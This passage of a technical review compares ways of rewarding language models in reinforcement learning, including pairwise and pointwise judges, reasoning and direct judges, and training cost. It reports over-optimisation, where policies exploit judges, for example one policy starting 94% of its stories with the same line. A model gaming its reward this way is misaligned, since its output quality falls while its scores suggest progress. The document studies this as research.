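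The case for pairwise rewards therefore depends on whether the judge is less biased, or more accurate on close pairs, when it compares outputs directly. Wang and colleagues make this argument too, and it holds up better under the test than the one about variance. Allowing ties also helps, because if the judge calls all six comparisons a tie and each tie counts as half a win, all four outputs get 1.5 and GRPO makes no update, just as with tied pointwise scores.

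The example also shows a limit of the variance theorem, which assumes that training maximises the raw rewards. The main experiments by Razin and colleagues use RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other outputs from each output's score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the varied group, RLOO's advantages are −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4. In the similar group they are a hundred times smaller, so training on such groups would be very slow.

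GRPO restores the size of the updates but doesn't make the scores more informative. Suppose the small gaps in the similar group reflect real differences, and the judge adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The noise is then as large as the real spread in scores, and GRPO magnifies both equally. The same noise would hardly matter in the varied group. Low reward variance can therefore slow GRPO too, by making its updates unreliable rather than small.

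### Reasoning judges against direct judges

Some training methods use a judge's verdicts without converting them into scores. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies one of these, online DPO. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a pairwise judge sees them in both orders and picks the better one each time. Training drops the pairs on which the two verdicts conflict and uses DPO to update the policy on the rest. The updated policy then writes new pairs for the next update.

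The task was creative writing. The team first trained a 32-billion-parameter judge, Gold, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as labels. Gold agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The team then used Gold to label more story pairs and trained two kinds of smaller Qwen3 judges on them. They fine-tuned direct judges, which answered "A" or "B", on these labels, and used GRPO to train reasoning judges, which wrote an analysis before answering.

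On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often than the direct judges did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the policies trained with the reasoning judges were usually worse. The table shows the difference between the best Elo ratings that the two kinds of policy reached when Gold compared their stories. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses. A positive difference favours the policy trained with the direct judge.

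| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the direct judge's policy, in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge trained the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings, and five of the intervals for its lead lie wholly above zero. The average lead is 126 points, which on the standard Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. In a curve fitted to the same results, doubling a direct judge's size added about 136 points to the policy's rating, roughly the same gain as using a direct judge instead of a reasoning judge. The intervals include uncertainty in the comparisons but not the variation from retraining the policies.

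One reasoning judge showed the same pattern during training. Its 4-billion-parameter version was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint trained the better policy. Both checkpoints have the same backbone, reasoning and training method, so this comparison supports the main claim more directly than the table does, though it covers only one judge.

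The table can't show that reasoning itself is harmful, because the two kinds of judge also had different training objectives. Raychev and colleagues describe the comparison as one between two practical training methods. One possible explanation for the result is that GRPO rewarded correct verdicts and not sound analyses, so the reasoning may have become less reliable on stories unlike those in the training data. Raychev and colleagues didn't test this.

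The larger doubt is about Gold, which supplied both the judges' labels and the final ratings. Gold is a direct judge from the Qwen3 family, and the smaller direct judges may share some of its preferences. The team therefore used another Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare the best policies in two settings. This model chose the direct judge's policy in only 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%), which the team calls inconclusive.

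The results of that check raise more doubt when split by judge size. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the direct judge's policy should have won about 69% of comparisons based on Gold's ratings, but it won 17 of 40 (42.5%). With 14-billion-parameter judges, it should have won about 82%, but it won 25 of 40 (62.5%). The second model evidently rated these stories differently from Gold. It isn't a human reader either, so the check can't show which of them was right.

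The team gave a reasoning judge an extra reward for correct verdicts when its majority verdict on a pair was right in both orders. Within a given pair and order, this bonus doubled the reward for every correct verdict and left wrong verdicts at zero. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancelled the doubling, so the bonus did almost nothing to make the judge more consistent.

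### Which rewards break down under pressure?

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising while the quality of its outputs falls. This can happen late in training even with a judge that looked good early on, so a comparison of judges depends on when training stops.

Raychev and colleagues tracked their policies for about 460 training steps. Between their peak and the end of training, policies trained by direct judges lost an average of 60 Elo points and those trained by reasoning judges lost 130. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the smaller policies near the end. A stronger policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment doesn't establish why the larger policies peaked earlier.

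The decline can cancel the benefit of training the judge. In one setting, a policy trained with a trained reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At that point, a policy trained with the same model as judge, but without any judge training, was rated 542. A comparison at the peak would have favoured the trained judge.

A high rating from Gold doesn't rule out over-optimisation either. When the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with the direct judge began with the same line. Gold compared individual stories, so it couldn't penalise this repetition, which a reader who asked for several stories would notice.

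Among the reward models that Razin and colleagues trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy mattered more as training continued. The imitations of ArmoRM improved the policy quickly at first, but true quality then levelled off sooner than it did with ArmoRM itself, and sometimes fell. For a given level of quality, accurate reward models also tended to leave the policy closer to its starting point in KL divergence. The best reward model for a short run may therefore not be the best one for a long run.

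These studies compare judges within one family. The image results from Wang and colleagues compare pointwise scores with pairwise verdicts, but the scores and verdicts come from different models. *RRC* compares the most closely matched regression-head and generative judges, but its team saved each policy every 100 steps and kept the version that did best on a validation set. Keeping the best version is sensible, but it hides any later decline. A matched test of over-optimisation would train a policy with each of the two *RRC* judges until quality fell, and measure quality throughout with people or an unrelated judge.

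The study shows that reinforcement learning can damage abilities outside the main test. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the Llama policy scored 55.4% before this training. With 3B judges, it fell to 52.3% when the reward came from a regression head, 52.4% with token probabilities and 54.4% with wins within the group. Win counts may reduce the damage, but the score rose above its starting point only when the judge voted eight times on each comparison.

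### Keeping comparisons affordable

Even if win counts train better policies, the comparisons take time to run. *RRC* reports the total training time for each reward, using 8B judges on the same hardware.

| Reward | Training time | AlpacaEval2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression head | 8.2 hours | 33.2 |
| Token probability | 10.5 hours | 35.8 |
| Wins within the group | 13.2 hours | 38.7 |
| Wins against anchors | 10.6 hours | 39.4 |
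| Wins within the group, eight votes each | 15.2 hours | 40.0 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 11.8 hours | 41.3 |

Anchors were faster here, even though they required 64 comparisons per group instead of 28. This may be because the team wrote the anchors in advance and each output can go to the judge as soon as it is finished.

Elapsed time also understates the computation. In the anchor version, eight votes require eight times as many judgements but add only 1.2 hours. Much of the extra work ran in parallel, because the team used eight copies of the judge on eight GPUs and scored outputs while the policy was training. With fewer GPUs, the extra votes would add more time.

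Song and colleagues describe two other methods, which compare each output with only part of its group. RRM can use a knockout tournament, and BRPO picks one output as the reference for the rest. BRPO needs only about one comparison per output, but if the reference is the best output, all the others lose and get the same reward. Song and colleagues note that the loss from this shortcut has not been quantified.

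Developers can also avoid the comparisons by using a pointwise judge for reinforcement learning, as Song and colleagues did with IRPM and Meta did with its chat characters.
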